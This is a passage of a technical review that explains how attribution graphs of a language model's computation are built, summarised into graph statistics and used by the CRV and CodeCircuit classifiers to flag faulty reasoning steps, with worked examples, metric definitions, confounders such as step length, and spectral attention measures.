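# Graph statistics as predictors of reasoning failure in language models, and their pitfalls

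## Attribution graphs, defect prediction and how error detectors are scored

Graph-based error detection is a family of methods for finding mistakes in a language model's reasoning. A researcher records the model's internal computation during one reasoning step and represents it as a graph. The researcher then summarizes the graph with a few dozen numbers, such as how many nodes it has and how densely they connect, and trains a classifier to predict from those numbers whether the step is wrong. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV).

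A detector that uses the graph of a model's internal computation to flag wrong reasoning steps can score well on a test set without responding to faulty reasoning. Wrong steps may be longer than right ones, come later in a solution or involve bigger numbers, and each of these differences could also change the graph. Anyone who wants to rely on such a detector has to check whether it responds to the faulty reasoning or to something simpler. The same problem arose in software engineering, where people have predicted bugs from measurements of code for decades, and many of the predictors turned out to measure mainly the size of the code.

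### Chain of thought and its steps

A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. Zhao and colleagues give an example from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, for the expression (7*((5+9)+7)). The model adds 5 and 9 to get 14, multiplies 7 by 14 to get 98, then adds 7 and answers 105. The right answer is 147. Each of the three calculations is a step, and the second is wrong because the model should have added 7 to 14 before multiplying.

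Training a classifier requires a label for every step. The sum 5 + 9 = 14 is correct and the premature multiplication is incorrect. The last step is ambiguous, because 98 + 7 does equal 105 but the 98 comes from the earlier mistake. Zhao and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by keeping each chain only up to its first incorrect step. For arithmetic, they accept a label only when a larger language model, acting as judge, agrees with a program that checks the state of the calculation. For word problems, they rely on the judge alone.

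*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models that write programs, where a step is a line of code.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. The text passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each token separately. Both parts add their results to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. These scores determine the probability of each token coming next.

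An attribution graph is a directed, weighted graph of which internal features of a model influenced which others, and the output, on one input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, worked out the version on which the graph classifiers rest. The MLPs are the first obstacle. Their individual neurons tend to respond to many unrelated concepts, so a graph with neurons for nodes would be hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a transcoder for each MLP: an auxiliary network that learns to imitate the MLP layer using a few active, more interpretable features. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write it as

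$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here *h* is the MLP's input at one token, *z* is the list of feature activations, and *h̃′* is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output. The transcoder learns the matrices *W* and the constants *b*, and the function *f* helps keep most entries of *z* at zero. In the transcoders that Zhao and colleagues trained, *h* has 4,096 entries and *z* has 131,072, all but the largest 128 of which are set to zero. Ideally each feature responds to a single concept. For instance, Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" that were active before the model had written the word.

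CRV and CodeCircuit both use per-layer transcoders, one for each MLP. Ameisen and colleagues preferred cross-layer transcoders, whose features also contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs.

A transcoder's output never quite equals the MLP's. For the input under study, the researcher computes the difference at every layer and token and adds it back as a fixed correction. The patched model then gives exactly the original output, though only on that input. The researcher also freezes the attention patterns (the weights that set how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the denominators that normalise the residual stream at the values they took when the model processed the input. The effect of one feature on the input to another is then linear, so doubling the source feature's activation doubles its contribution.

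The nodes of the graph are the active features, the embeddings of the input tokens (the numbers with which each token enters the model), the logits of the likeliest output tokens, and the corrections, which researchers call error nodes. For per-layer transcoders, He and colleagues give the weight of the edge from node *i* to a later node *j* as

$$w_{ij} = a_i \; v_{\text{in},j}^{\top} \, J_{ij} \, v_{\text{out},i}$$

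- *a<sub>i</sub>* is the activation of the source node, that is, how strongly it fires on this input.
- *v*<sub>out,*i*</sub> is the direction in the residual stream along which the source adds its output. For a transcoder feature it is a column of *W<sub>dec</sub>*.
- *v*<sub>in,*j*</sub> is the direction to which the target responds, a row of *W<sub>enc</sub>*. The sign ⊤ marks a transpose, which makes the whole product a single number.
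- *J<sub>ij</sub>* is a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a change in the residual stream at the source's position alters the stream at the target's position. It adds up every route between the two, either straight along the stream or through attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer), and each passage through a head carries that head's frozen attention weight.

If the source is an embedding or error node, its vector replaces the product of *a<sub>i</sub>* and *v*<sub>out,*i*</sub>. With cross-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues sum the same expression over all the layers the source contributes to.

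If a source feature has activation 3 and the rest of the expression comes to 0.5, the edge weight is 1.5. If the target's only other incoming edges are −0.4 from a token embedding and 0.2 from an error node, its input is 1.3, apart from any fixed bias, and this determines its activation. In the patched and frozen model, the weights are therefore exact contributions to a sum, which is much stronger than a correlation. The original model could still reach the same output by another mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs against the original model by switching off its features one at a time and measuring the effect on later features. Over 20 prompts, the influence the graphs assigned had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects.

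Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so researchers prune. They take the absolute value of every edge weight, so that inhibition counts the same as excitation, and rescale the weights into each node to sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix *A*. The entries of *A*² give the strength of two-edge paths, those of *A*³ of three-edge paths, and so on, and the total influence along all paths is

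$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. Each node's score is its total influence on the output logits, weighted by their probabilities. By default Ameisen and colleagues keep the top nodes that together account for 80% of the influence, and then the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the nodes about tenfold and the edges about five-hundredfold.

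A graph's node count depends heavily on the pruning threshold. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph of one acronym-completion prompt at four thresholds and got 236 nodes at 95%, 137 at 90%, 55 at 80% and 27 at 70%. They call their choice of thresholds arbitrary, made to keep graphs readable. Other studies use different settings. Hanna and Ameisen compute edges for at most 7,500 features, while Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, stop at 4,096 and keep 95% of edge influence. Raw node counts can therefore be compared within a study that keeps its settings fixed, but comparisons between studies mean little.

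Graph statistics also depend on the type of transcoder. On one analogy prompt, the average path from input to output in the same model was 2.3 edges long with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. The nodes can also differ between training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders and found that about half of the active features in late layers match a single neuron of the original MLP. The remaining features vary more from one training run to the next. Counts and averages may change less with retraining than the identities of particular nodes, but this needs to be tested.

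### What the graph omits

The largest gap is that attribution graphs don't explain why attention moved information between tokens. They treat attention patterns as fixed, so they show only what information moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which is accurate but uninformative because it doesn't show how the model came to attend to that word. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues write that the graphs are "essentially useless" in many such cases.

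*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled part of the gap. It broke each attention score down into interactions between pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to, and recorded how much each attention head contributed to each edge. On the multiple-choice question, this revealed "correct answer" features at the right option. The drawback is that the method used a different kind of feature, with which effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear. CRV and CodeCircuit both hold attention fixed, which limits their use for studying reasoning. A model could plausibly go wrong by copying the wrong number from an earlier line, and the graph of that step would show that the number was copied but not why attention selected it.

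Error nodes leave a further gap. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any trace that reaches one stops there. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that their best cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, left about 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. The graphs' completeness score, which is the share of each node's incoming influence that comes from nodes other than error nodes, averaged over nodes according to their importance, was 0.90. Their replacement score, a stricter measure that counts only influence travelling from the input tokens to the output and none from error nodes, was 0.62. Per-layer transcoders tend to have lower replacement scores. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report 0.37 for per-layer transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer ones. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a review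 with contributors from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) say that error nodes are often so common that researchers cannot trace the important circuits.

One statistic from He and colleagues divides the total weight of edges from error nodes by the total weight of edges from features. They interpret a high value as a sign of fragile logic, but a detector that relies on this ratio could be picking up odd wording instead. A transcoder approximates an MLP best on text like its training text, so unusual text produces large errors whether or not the reasoning is sound. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes.

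By default, the graph also shows only features that fired, so it leaves out suppressed features even when their absence matters. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes makes up an answer because features for a familiar name have suppressed the features for "can't answer".

Each attribution graph covers one prediction on one text. Lindsey and colleagues note that a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general. A reasoning step usually spans several tokens, so researchers must choose the token at which to draw the graph. Zhao and colleagues use the last one. Because the nodes differ between steps, thousands of graphs are hard to compare feature by feature. The graph classifiers therefore use graph statistics, each a single number computed from a graph. Density is the number of edges divided by the number of possible edges. Degree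 centrality measures how many connections a node has, and betweenness centrality measures how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. For each centrality, a classifier receives the mean or maximum over all nodes.

### Defect prediction

Defect prediction is a branch of software engineering that tries to predict which parts of a program contain bugs before anyone has found them. The engineer first chooses a unit to measure, which can be a class (a bundle of related data and functions), a source file, or a binary (a compiled component such as a library). Some measurements describe the unit's current code, such as how many lines it has, how many branches its logic has, or how many other units it depends on. Others describe its history, such as how often developers have changed it and how many people have worked on it. Some researchers also represent the program as a graph,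 with units as nodes and dependencies as edges, and compute the centrality of each unit.

The label usually comes from the project's own records. The engineer finds the changes that fixed reported bugs and marks the units they touched as defective. A classifier, often logistic regression or a large set of decision trees, learns from these labeled units how the measurements relate to defects. It then ranks other units, such as those in the next release, by their estimated chance of being defective, so a team without time to review them all can start with the highest-ranked ones.

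The graph classifiers follow the same recipe with different ingredients. In the table, "module" stands for whichever unit the engineer has chosen.

| | Defect prediction | Graph classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Project | Task, on a given model |
| Unit | Module | Reasoning step |
| Size | Lines of code | Tokens |
| Measurements | Code and history metrics | Graph statistics |
| Label | A later bug fix touched the module | A program or a judge found the step incorrect |

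The analogy between code metrics and graph statistics is imperfect. Code metrics mostly describe the finished code, whereas graph statistics describe the process that generated a step. Graph statistics also depend on the choice of transcoder and pruning threshold, while two engineers who count the lines of a file by the same rule will get the same number. Measurements of a programmer writing code would be a closer analogue. CodeCircuit illustrates the difference, because each line of generated code could be measured with either code metrics or graph statistics.

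Size also works differently, because a file's size counts only its own lines, while the graph of a step can include nodes at any earlier token, in the problem statement or in previous steps. A very short step at the end of a long solution may therefore have a large graph. Steps also come in a fixed order and depend on one another more tightly than the files of a project do. A researcher can label a step as soon as the model has written it, while a bug in a file may take years to surface. The parallel is close enough to suggest which checks to run on a graph classifier, but not to predict their results.

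### AUROC, AUPR and FPR@95

A classifier of this kind gives every step an error score, and the user flags the steps that score above some threshold. Zhao and colleagues treat incorrect steps as the positive class and report three summary scores. These rest on three simpler quantities, each of which changes with the threshold:

- The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of incorrect steps that the user flags.
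- The false positive rate is the share of correct steps that the user flags by mistake.
- Precision is the share of flagged steps that really are incorrect.

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 50% on average, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

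AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Its chance level is the share of incorrect steps in the data, so it varies between datasets and can be very low when errors are rare.

FPR@95 is the share of correct steps that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the incorrect ones. Lower is better. If no threshold gives exactly 95%, Zhao and colleagues use the nearest one that catches more.

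As an example, a classifier ranks ten steps from most to least likely to be incorrect, and the two that are actually incorrect come first and fourth. There are 2 × 8 = 16 ways to pair an incorrect step with a correct one. The first incorrect step ranks above all eight correct steps and the second ranks above six, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 87.5%. A common method for calculating the AUPR is to average the precision at the rank of each incorrect step. The precision is 1/1 at the first rank and 2/4 at the fourth, so the AUPR is 75%, against a chance level of 20%. To catch at least 95% of the two incorrect steps, the user has to catch both by flagging the top four steps. These include two of the eight correct steps, so the FPR@95 is 25%.

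If the incorrect step in fourth place drops to the bottom of the list, the AUROC falls to 8/16, no better than chance, and the FPR@95 rises to 100%, because the user must flag every step to catch the last error. The AUPR is still 60%, three times its chance level, because the top step is still an error. This classifier would suit a user who can check only one step in ten, but it would be worthless to one who must not miss an error. All three scores depend only on the order in which the classifier ranks the steps, so they can be computed the same way for a ranking by number of tokens, which uses no graph.

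## Classifying reasoning steps from attribution graphs

CRV reduces the attribution graph of each reasoning step to 55 numbers, which a classifier uses to calculate an error score. Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, released CRV in October 2025 and revised it in February 2026. CodeCircuit reuses most of CRV's design.

### From a reasoning step to a graph

CRV uses Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers. Zhao and colleagues trained a transcoder for each layer on 10 billion tokens from RedPajama-V2, a public collection of web text. They then had the model solve many problems, and they split its solutions into steps.

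Each graph is drawn at the step's last token, so it describes how the model predicts the next token, after the step is complete. For the faulty step 7 * 14 = 98 from the earlier example, it describes what the model computes after writing 98. Features at earlier tokens, such as the 7 and the 14, can appear in the graph only if they influence what the model writes next.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is the open-source library that computes these graphs. It starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability, and works backwards. One backward pass gives the direct effects of all earlier nodes on a single target node, so the amount of computation grows with the number of targets. The number of active features grows linearly with input length, so the library lets users cap how many it traces.

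CRV caps each graph at 4,096 features. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the graphs that Zhao and colleagues plot have roughly 0.5 to 2 million active features each, so the cap keeps less than 1% of them. Pruning then keeps only the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which leaves roughly 1,750 to 2,750 features.

The classifier uses gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence. Each tree sorts the steps by a few thresholds, such as a density above 0.25, and each new tree corrects some of the remaining errors.

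### The statistics

Zhao and colleagues group the 55 numbers into three families. Most of them describe the pruned graph.

| Family | Statistics | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Active features before pruning; features and error nodes left after pruning; probability of the likeliest next token; entropy of the output | 5 |
| Node | Mean influence of all nodes; total and mean influence of error nodes; mean, maximum and standard deviation of the features' activations; number of features left in each of the 32 layers | 38 |
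| Topological | Number of edges; density; sum, mean and standard deviation of edge weights; mean and maximum degree centrality; mean and maximum betweenness centrality; number of disconnected pieces; average shortest path; shortest path from any input token to any output token | 12 |

Entropy is −Σ *p* log *p* over the candidate next tokens. It is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token and high when the model spreads it over many tokens.

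Zhao and colleagues chose the statistics with particular failures in mind. They suspected that a sparse or fragmented graph might indicate a breakdown in information flow, and that a very high maximum activation might mean a single feature decided the outcome. They included counts by layer to see whether errors are associated with activity at a particular depth.

For a graph with a set of nodes *V* and a set of edges *E*, density and degree centrality are

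$$\rho = \frac{|E|}{|V|(|V|-1)}, \qquad C_D(v) = \frac{\deg(v)}{|V|-1}$$

where deg(*v*) is the number of edges into or out of node *v*. Betweenness centrality is

$$C_B(v) = \frac{1}{(|V|-1)(|V|-2)} \sum_{s \neq v \neq t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

Here σ<sub>st</sub> is the number of shortest paths from *s* to *t*, and σ<sub>st</sub>(*v*) is the number of those that pass through *v*. The fraction in front rescales the sum to lie between 0 and 1. He and colleagues omit it, but NetworkX, a widely used Python library for graphs, applies it by default to directed graphs.

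The last topological statistic is the smallest distance *d*(*s*, *t*) over all input tokens *s* and output tokens *t*:

$$d_{\min} = \min_{s \in \text{inputs},\; t \in \text{outputs}} d(s,t)$$

If no path exists, He and colleagues record −1.

### A worked example

Take a pruned graph with six nodes: an input token T, an error node E, three features A, B and C, and an output token L. It has seven edges, with these weights:

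- T → A: 3
- T → B: 2
- A → C: 3
- B → C: −1
- E → C: 1
- B → L: 1
- C → L: 4

**Density.** A graph with six nodes can have up to 6 × 5 = 30 directed edges, so with seven edges its density is 7/30, or 0.23. Attribution graphs have no cycles, so each pair of nodes can have at most one of its two possible edges, and the density cannot exceed 0.5. On GSM8K it ranges from about 0.20 to 0.32. A graph with 2,000 nodes and a density of 0.25 has about a million edges.

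**Degree centrality.** C has four of five possible edges, which gives 0.8, the highest value in this graph. The mean over all six nodes is 14/30, or 0.47. In every directed graph, this mean is exactly twice the density, because each edge adds one to the degree of two nodes. Two of the twelve topological statistics therefore carry the same information.

**Betweenness centrality.** Suppose first that all edges count equally. Two shortest paths run from T to C, one through A and one through B, so A and B each get half a point. The shortest path from T to L goes through B, so B gets another point. The shortest paths from A to L and from E to L both go through C, so C gets two points. Dividing by 5 × 4 = 20 gives 0.025 for A, 0.075 for B and 0.1 for C.

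CRV uses a weighted version, whose result depends on how the researcher converts weights into distances. By default, NetworkX treats a large weight as a long distance. But a large weight in an attribution graph means a strong influence, which is more natural to treat as a short distance. If the distances are the absolute weights, the route from T to L through B has length 2 + 1 = 3 and the route through A and C has length 3 + 3 + 4 = 10, so the shortest path avoids the strongest connections. If the distances are the reciprocals of the weights, the route through A and C is shorter, at about 0.92 against 1.5.

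| Node | Degree centrality | Betweenness, equal edges | Betweenness, weight as distance | Betweenness, 1/weight as distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| L | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues list weighted betweenness among their features but don't give the conversion. A classifier could learn from any of the three versions, as long as the number differs between correct and incorrect steps. The choice matters more for interpretation. He and colleagues associate sound reasoning with high-centrality features that coordinate the computation, but in the example, the conversion determines whether A or B looks like such a feature.

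**Path lengths.** The shortest path from T to L is T → B → L, which has 2 edges. Zhao and colleagues expected this length to be particularly informative, because a long or missing path could mean that the model is ignoring its prompt. On real graphs it may hardly vary, because a single surviving edge from any prompt token directly to the output makes the length 1. The average shortest path needs a convention for pairs of nodes, since no path in an attribution graph leads backwards. If the direction of the edges is ignored, the 15 pairs of nodes in the example are 1.6 edges apart on average.

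The influence statistics in the node family also need careful interpretation. He et al., who use almost the same features as CRV, compute them from cumulative scores. A node's cumulative score is the share of total influence held by that node and all nodes ranked above it. If the top four nodes hold 40%, 20%, 12% and 8% of the influence, their scores are 0.40, 0.60, 0.72 and 0.80, with a mean of 0.63. If eight nodes hold 10% each, the mean is 0.45. A high mean therefore indicates that a few nodes dominate, followed by a long tail of weak ones.

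CRV's influence statistics appear to work the same way. On GSM8K, Zhao and colleagues plot means of about 0.60 to 0.66, far higher than the average individual influence of some 2,000 nodes would be. If they do work this way, the names are misleading, because the weakest nodes have the highest scores. A large "total influence" of error nodes could mean only that there are many weak ones.

### Results on three datasets

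Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on two synthetic datasets and on GSM8K. The Boolean problems combine True and False with "and", "or" and "not". The arithmetic problems combine single-digit integers by addition, subtraction and multiplication. Each synthetic dataset has four difficulty levels, with 3, 5, 7 or 10 operators per expression, and nearly every level has 10,000 expressions. The model solves 94.8% of the arithmetic problems with three operators but only 52.8% of those with ten. Most individual steps are still correct, since one mistake is enough to make the final answer wrong.

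The comparison includes ten baselines. Five use only the logits at the end of the step. For example, MaxProb is the probability of the most likely next token, and Energy combines all the logits into one number that reflects their overall size, which the probabilities discard. Three others measure how the model's hidden states (its residual stream) change from layer to layer. The last two are probes, small classifiers that Zhao and colleagues trained on the average hidden state of a step. The table shows how each classifier performs on the same kind of problem it was trained on.

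| Dataset | Steps | Incorrect steps | CRV's AUROC | Best baseline's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.87 | 58.81 (MaxProb) |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.47 | 76.45 (Energy) |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.17 | 62.55 (Energy) |

CRV also beats every baseline on AUPR and FPR@95. Its strongest result is on arithmetic, where it flags 37% of the correct steps when set to catch 95% of the incorrect ones, compared with 63% for the best baseline. On Boolean problems and GSM8K, CRV flags about four-fifths of the correct steps at the same setting, so a user who must catch nearly every error would save little work.

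Zhao and colleagues suggest that structured problems make the model compute in a very regular way, so that errors stand out. CRV's margins over the best baseline fit this explanation: 17 and 16 points on the synthetic datasets and 8 on GSM8K. Its AUROC scores fit less well, because Boolean expressions are at least as regular as arithmetic, yet CRV's AUROC on them is much closer to its AUROC on word problems than to its AUROC on arithmetic.

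Zhao and colleagues evaluated arithmetic problems with 5, 7 and 10 operators separately, and CRV outperformed the baselines they plotted at each level, so its advantage does not come only from telling hard problems from easy ones. They left out problems with 3 operators because the model made too few mistakes on them.

They also tested whether the results depend on the transcoders' training data. After they trained the transcoders further on chat conversations, the AUROC rose from 75.87 to 76.04 on Boolean problems and from 70.17 to 72.01 on GSM8K, and fell from 92.47 to 91.39 on arithmetic. The statistics therefore remain about equally predictive when the transcoders change somewhat. But both versions share the same initial training, so the test does not show how much the statistics would differ between transcoders trained separately.

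### Which statistics carry the signal

Zhao and colleagues removed one family of statistics at a time and retrained the arithmetic classifier to find out which family matters most. Removing the node statistics hurt performance most, lowering the AUROC from 92.47 to 88.31 and raising the FPR@95 from 37% to 49%. Without the global statistics, the AUROC was 89.62 and the FPR@95 was 45%. Removing the topological statistics had the smallest effect, with an AUROC of 90.89 and an FPR@95 of 39%.

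A classifier with no information about density, centrality or path length still scores 14 points above the best baseline. Zhao and colleagues conclude that, on this task, the state of individual features matters more than the overall structure of the graph. Some of the numbers in what they call a "structural fingerprint" do not measure structure. Output probability and entropy are ordinary measures of confidence that require no graph. Used alone, as the MaxProb and Entropy baselines, they reach AUROCs of 61.87 and 60.03 on arithmetic. Activation statistics require transcoders, but use the graph only to select which features to include.

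"Structural" could arguably also cover statistics that depend on the connections between nodes but are not topological in the narrow sense. Feature counts after pruning are an example, because pruning uses the edges. The total count measures how widely influence is spread through the graph, and the counts by layer show where in the model the influential features are.

The ablation can't show how much each kind of information contributes, because the families overlap. The 32 layer counts add up to the number of features left after pruning, so this number is still available when the global family is removed. The number of edges and the density together determine the total number of nodes. The drop in performance after removing a family therefore reflects only the information that the other two can't replace. Removing the topological statistics could cause a small drop even if they are quite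 predictive, if the remaining numbers contain much the same information. The drop from removing the global statistics could come from losing the confidence measures, the size of the graph or both. Training on each family alone, and on the two confidence measures alone, would help separate these explanations.

A purer test would use only descriptions of the paths through the graph. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closer. It compares five descriptors, including the average length of paths, the number of layers they cross and the distance they span in the text. The averages differed between 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers from Gemma 3-4B-IT, a small Google model that accepts images. This is weaker evidence than CRV's held-out tests, because individual answers can be hard to classify even when the group averages differ.

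None of CRV's statistics describes what a feature represents. Replacing an addition feature in a graph with a multiplication feature in the same layer, with the same activation and connections, would leave all 55 numbers unchanged. The classifier can therefore detect an error like the premature multiplication in 7 * 14 = 98 only through side effects on the graph's size, activity or shape. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier does not check whether the right features are active, and suggest this as future work.

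### Simpler classifiers

Zhao and colleagues also trained two other classifiers on the same 55 numbers. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \cdots + w_{55}x_{55}$$

where *p* is the estimated probability that the step is incorrect, the *x* values are the statistics, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Each statistic pushes the estimate in one direction only, whatever the values of the others. A random forest averages many decision trees that are trained independently of one another, and can represent more complicated relationships. The table gives the AUROC of each.

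| Classifier | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76.40 | 89.50 | 73.80 |
| Random forest | 61.71 | 92.99 | 71.70 |
| Gradient boosting | 75.87 | 92.47 | 70.17 |

Gradient boosting is not the best classifier on any dataset by any of the three measures. Logistic regression, for example, does slightly better on Boolean problems and nearly four points better on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues chose gradient boosting because it performs fairly well throughout and shows which statistics it relies on. They therefore did not get their headline results by picking the highest score from several classifiers.

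Logistic regression does well on two of the three datasets, so much of the signal there is simple. Incorrect steps mostly have higher or lower values of certain statistics, and gradient boosting gains nothing from interactions between them. On arithmetic, however, logistic regression has an AUPR of only 11.5, against 28.9 for gradient boosting and 43.7 for the random forest, so the tree-based models are much better at ranking real errors near the top.

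For GSM8K, Zhao and colleagues plot five of the most predictive statistics and report Cohen's *d* for each, which is the difference between the averages for correct and incorrect steps divided by their standard deviation. The largest is 0.855, for the number of active features before pruning, followed by 0.719 for the number left after pruning, 0.662 for mean influence, 0.600 for density and 0.529 for mean edge weight.

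If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a *d* of 0.855 would correspond to an AUROC of about 73% for that count alone, and density alone would reach about 66%. These conversions are rough because the real distributions may have other shapes. Even so, the count appears to do about as well on GSM8K as the full CRV classifier, which scores 70.17. Hanna and colleagues note that this count grows linearly with input length, so length is an obvious possible confounder.

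### The overlap between correct and incorrect steps

The distributions of these five statistics for correct and incorrect steps overlap, although Zhao and colleagues describe them as clearly distinct. Two bell curves with a *d* of 0.855 still share about two-thirds of their area, so many incorrect steps have values typical of correct ones. The differences are statistically significant, but with thousands of steps even a small difference would be.

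Correct and incorrect steps also overlap when all the statistics are combined. Zhao and colleagues projected the 55 numbers onto two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. The incorrect steps form a dense cluster inside the wider cloud of correct ones. They call many of the errors "near misses", computations that closely resemble valid ones. They call a region containing only correct steps a "zone of computational integrity" and argue that CRV works by learning the region's complex boundary.

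It is plausible that the incorrect steps are near misses, but the projection is weak evidence for this. Principal component analysis ignores the labels, so the two directions it selects may not include those that best separate correct from incorrect steps. The zone containing only correct steps is more doubtful, because only about 250 of the Boolean steps are incorrect, compared with more than 126,000 correct ones. A sample this small will seldom include extreme values, so some outlying regions would contain only correct steps even if the two groups had the same distribution. The logistic regression results are also evidence against a complex boundary on Boolean problems and GSM8K, where a weighted sum matches or beats the trees.

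*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compared the attribution graphs of 23 failures on tests of mathematics, programming and instruction following, and similarly found no single structural measurement that divided them into clearly separate clusters. The sample is too small to rule out subtler patterns, but it shows no sign that different kinds of failure have easily recognizable graph shapes.

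### A scientific instrument

Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a "scientific instrument" and write that it is too computationally intensive to serve as a practical verifier. They trained the transcoders on 32 high-end GPUs. Each reasoning step then requires its own graph, with up to 4,096 features and ten output tokens as targets. At 16 targets per batch, a single step can take up to 257 batches of backward passes, and the three datasets contain about 290,000 steps. MaxProb, by contrast, uses a probability that the model has already computed.

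A hidden confounder would also matter more for this purpose. A practical verifier that relied on text length could still be useful, as long as errors kept occurring mainly in longer or shorter texts. But if a tool meant to show how reasoning fails relied on text length, researchers would mistake a property of the text for a property of the reasoning.

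## Predictors built on attention graphs and on the written reasoning

Other researchers predict errors from graphs that are easier to build than CRV's attribution graphs. An attention graph links the tokens of a text by attention weights, which the model computes anyway. A graph of the written reasoning links steps that depend on one another, and building it requires only the text. The three kinds of graph record different things, though researchers describe all of them as the structure of a model's reasoning.

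| | Attribution graph | Attention graph | Graph of written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Features, input tokens, errors, output tokens | Tokens | Steps |
| Edges | Linear effect of one node on another | Attention weight between two tokens | Dependency of one step on another |
| Source of the edges | Backward passes with attention frozen | An ordinary forward pass | A person or language model reading the text |
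| Main omission | Why attention chose its targets | What the MLPs compute | Anything the model did not write down |

An attention graph consists of the quantities that an attribution graph holds fixed, so the two are nearly complementary. A finding about one therefore can't confirm a finding about the other.

### Spectral measures of attention

Noël (2026), in *Geometry of Reason*, used attention graphs to classify mathematical proofs as valid or invalid. Noël gives a language model the text of a proof and takes the attention matrix *A* of each head, where *A<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight with which token *i* attends to token *j*. The method needs an undirected graph, so Noël averages each weight with its reverse, and then averages the result over all heads in a layer:

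$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}(A + A^{\top}), \qquad L = D - W$$

Here *D* is the diagonal matrix of each token's total edge weight, and *L* is the graph's Laplacian. The Laplacian has one eigenvalue per token, 0 = λ<sub>1</sub> ≤ λ<sub>2</sub> ≤ … ≤ λ<sub>N</sub>, and each eigenvector assigns a number to every token. Eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues change more sharply between strongly connected tokens, like higher frequencies in sound.

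The Fiedler value is λ<sub>2</sub>. It is zero if the graph falls into separate pieces and tends to rise as the pieces become better connected. The high-frequency energy ratio (HFER) also uses the hidden states *X*, with one row per token. If the columns of *U* are the eigenvectors, then

$$\hat{X} = U^{\top}X, \qquad \text{HFER} = \frac{\sum_{m>K} \lVert \hat{X}_m \rVert^2}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} \lVert \hat{X}_m \rVert^2}$$

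where *K* is normally half the number of tokens. A low HFER means that tokens connected by strong attention tend to have similar hidden states. Noël also computes smoothness, a related measure of this similarity, and spectral entropy, which is high when the energy is spread over many frequencies.

In a three-token example, the second token places 0.8 of its attention on the first, the third places 0.8 on the second, and each places the rest on itself. The symmetrized graph is a chain with two edges of weight 0.4. Its Laplacian eigenvalues are 0, 0.4 and 1.2, so the Fiedler value is 0.4. If the third token divides its 0.8 equally between the other two, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.6 and 1.0, and the Fiedler value rises to 0.6.

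Suppose each hidden state in the original chain is a single number and only the largest eigenvalue counts as high frequency. The values 1, 2, 3 along the chain give an HFER of 0. Reordering them to 1, 3, 2 raises it to 0.11, because neighbors differ more.

### Results on formal proofs

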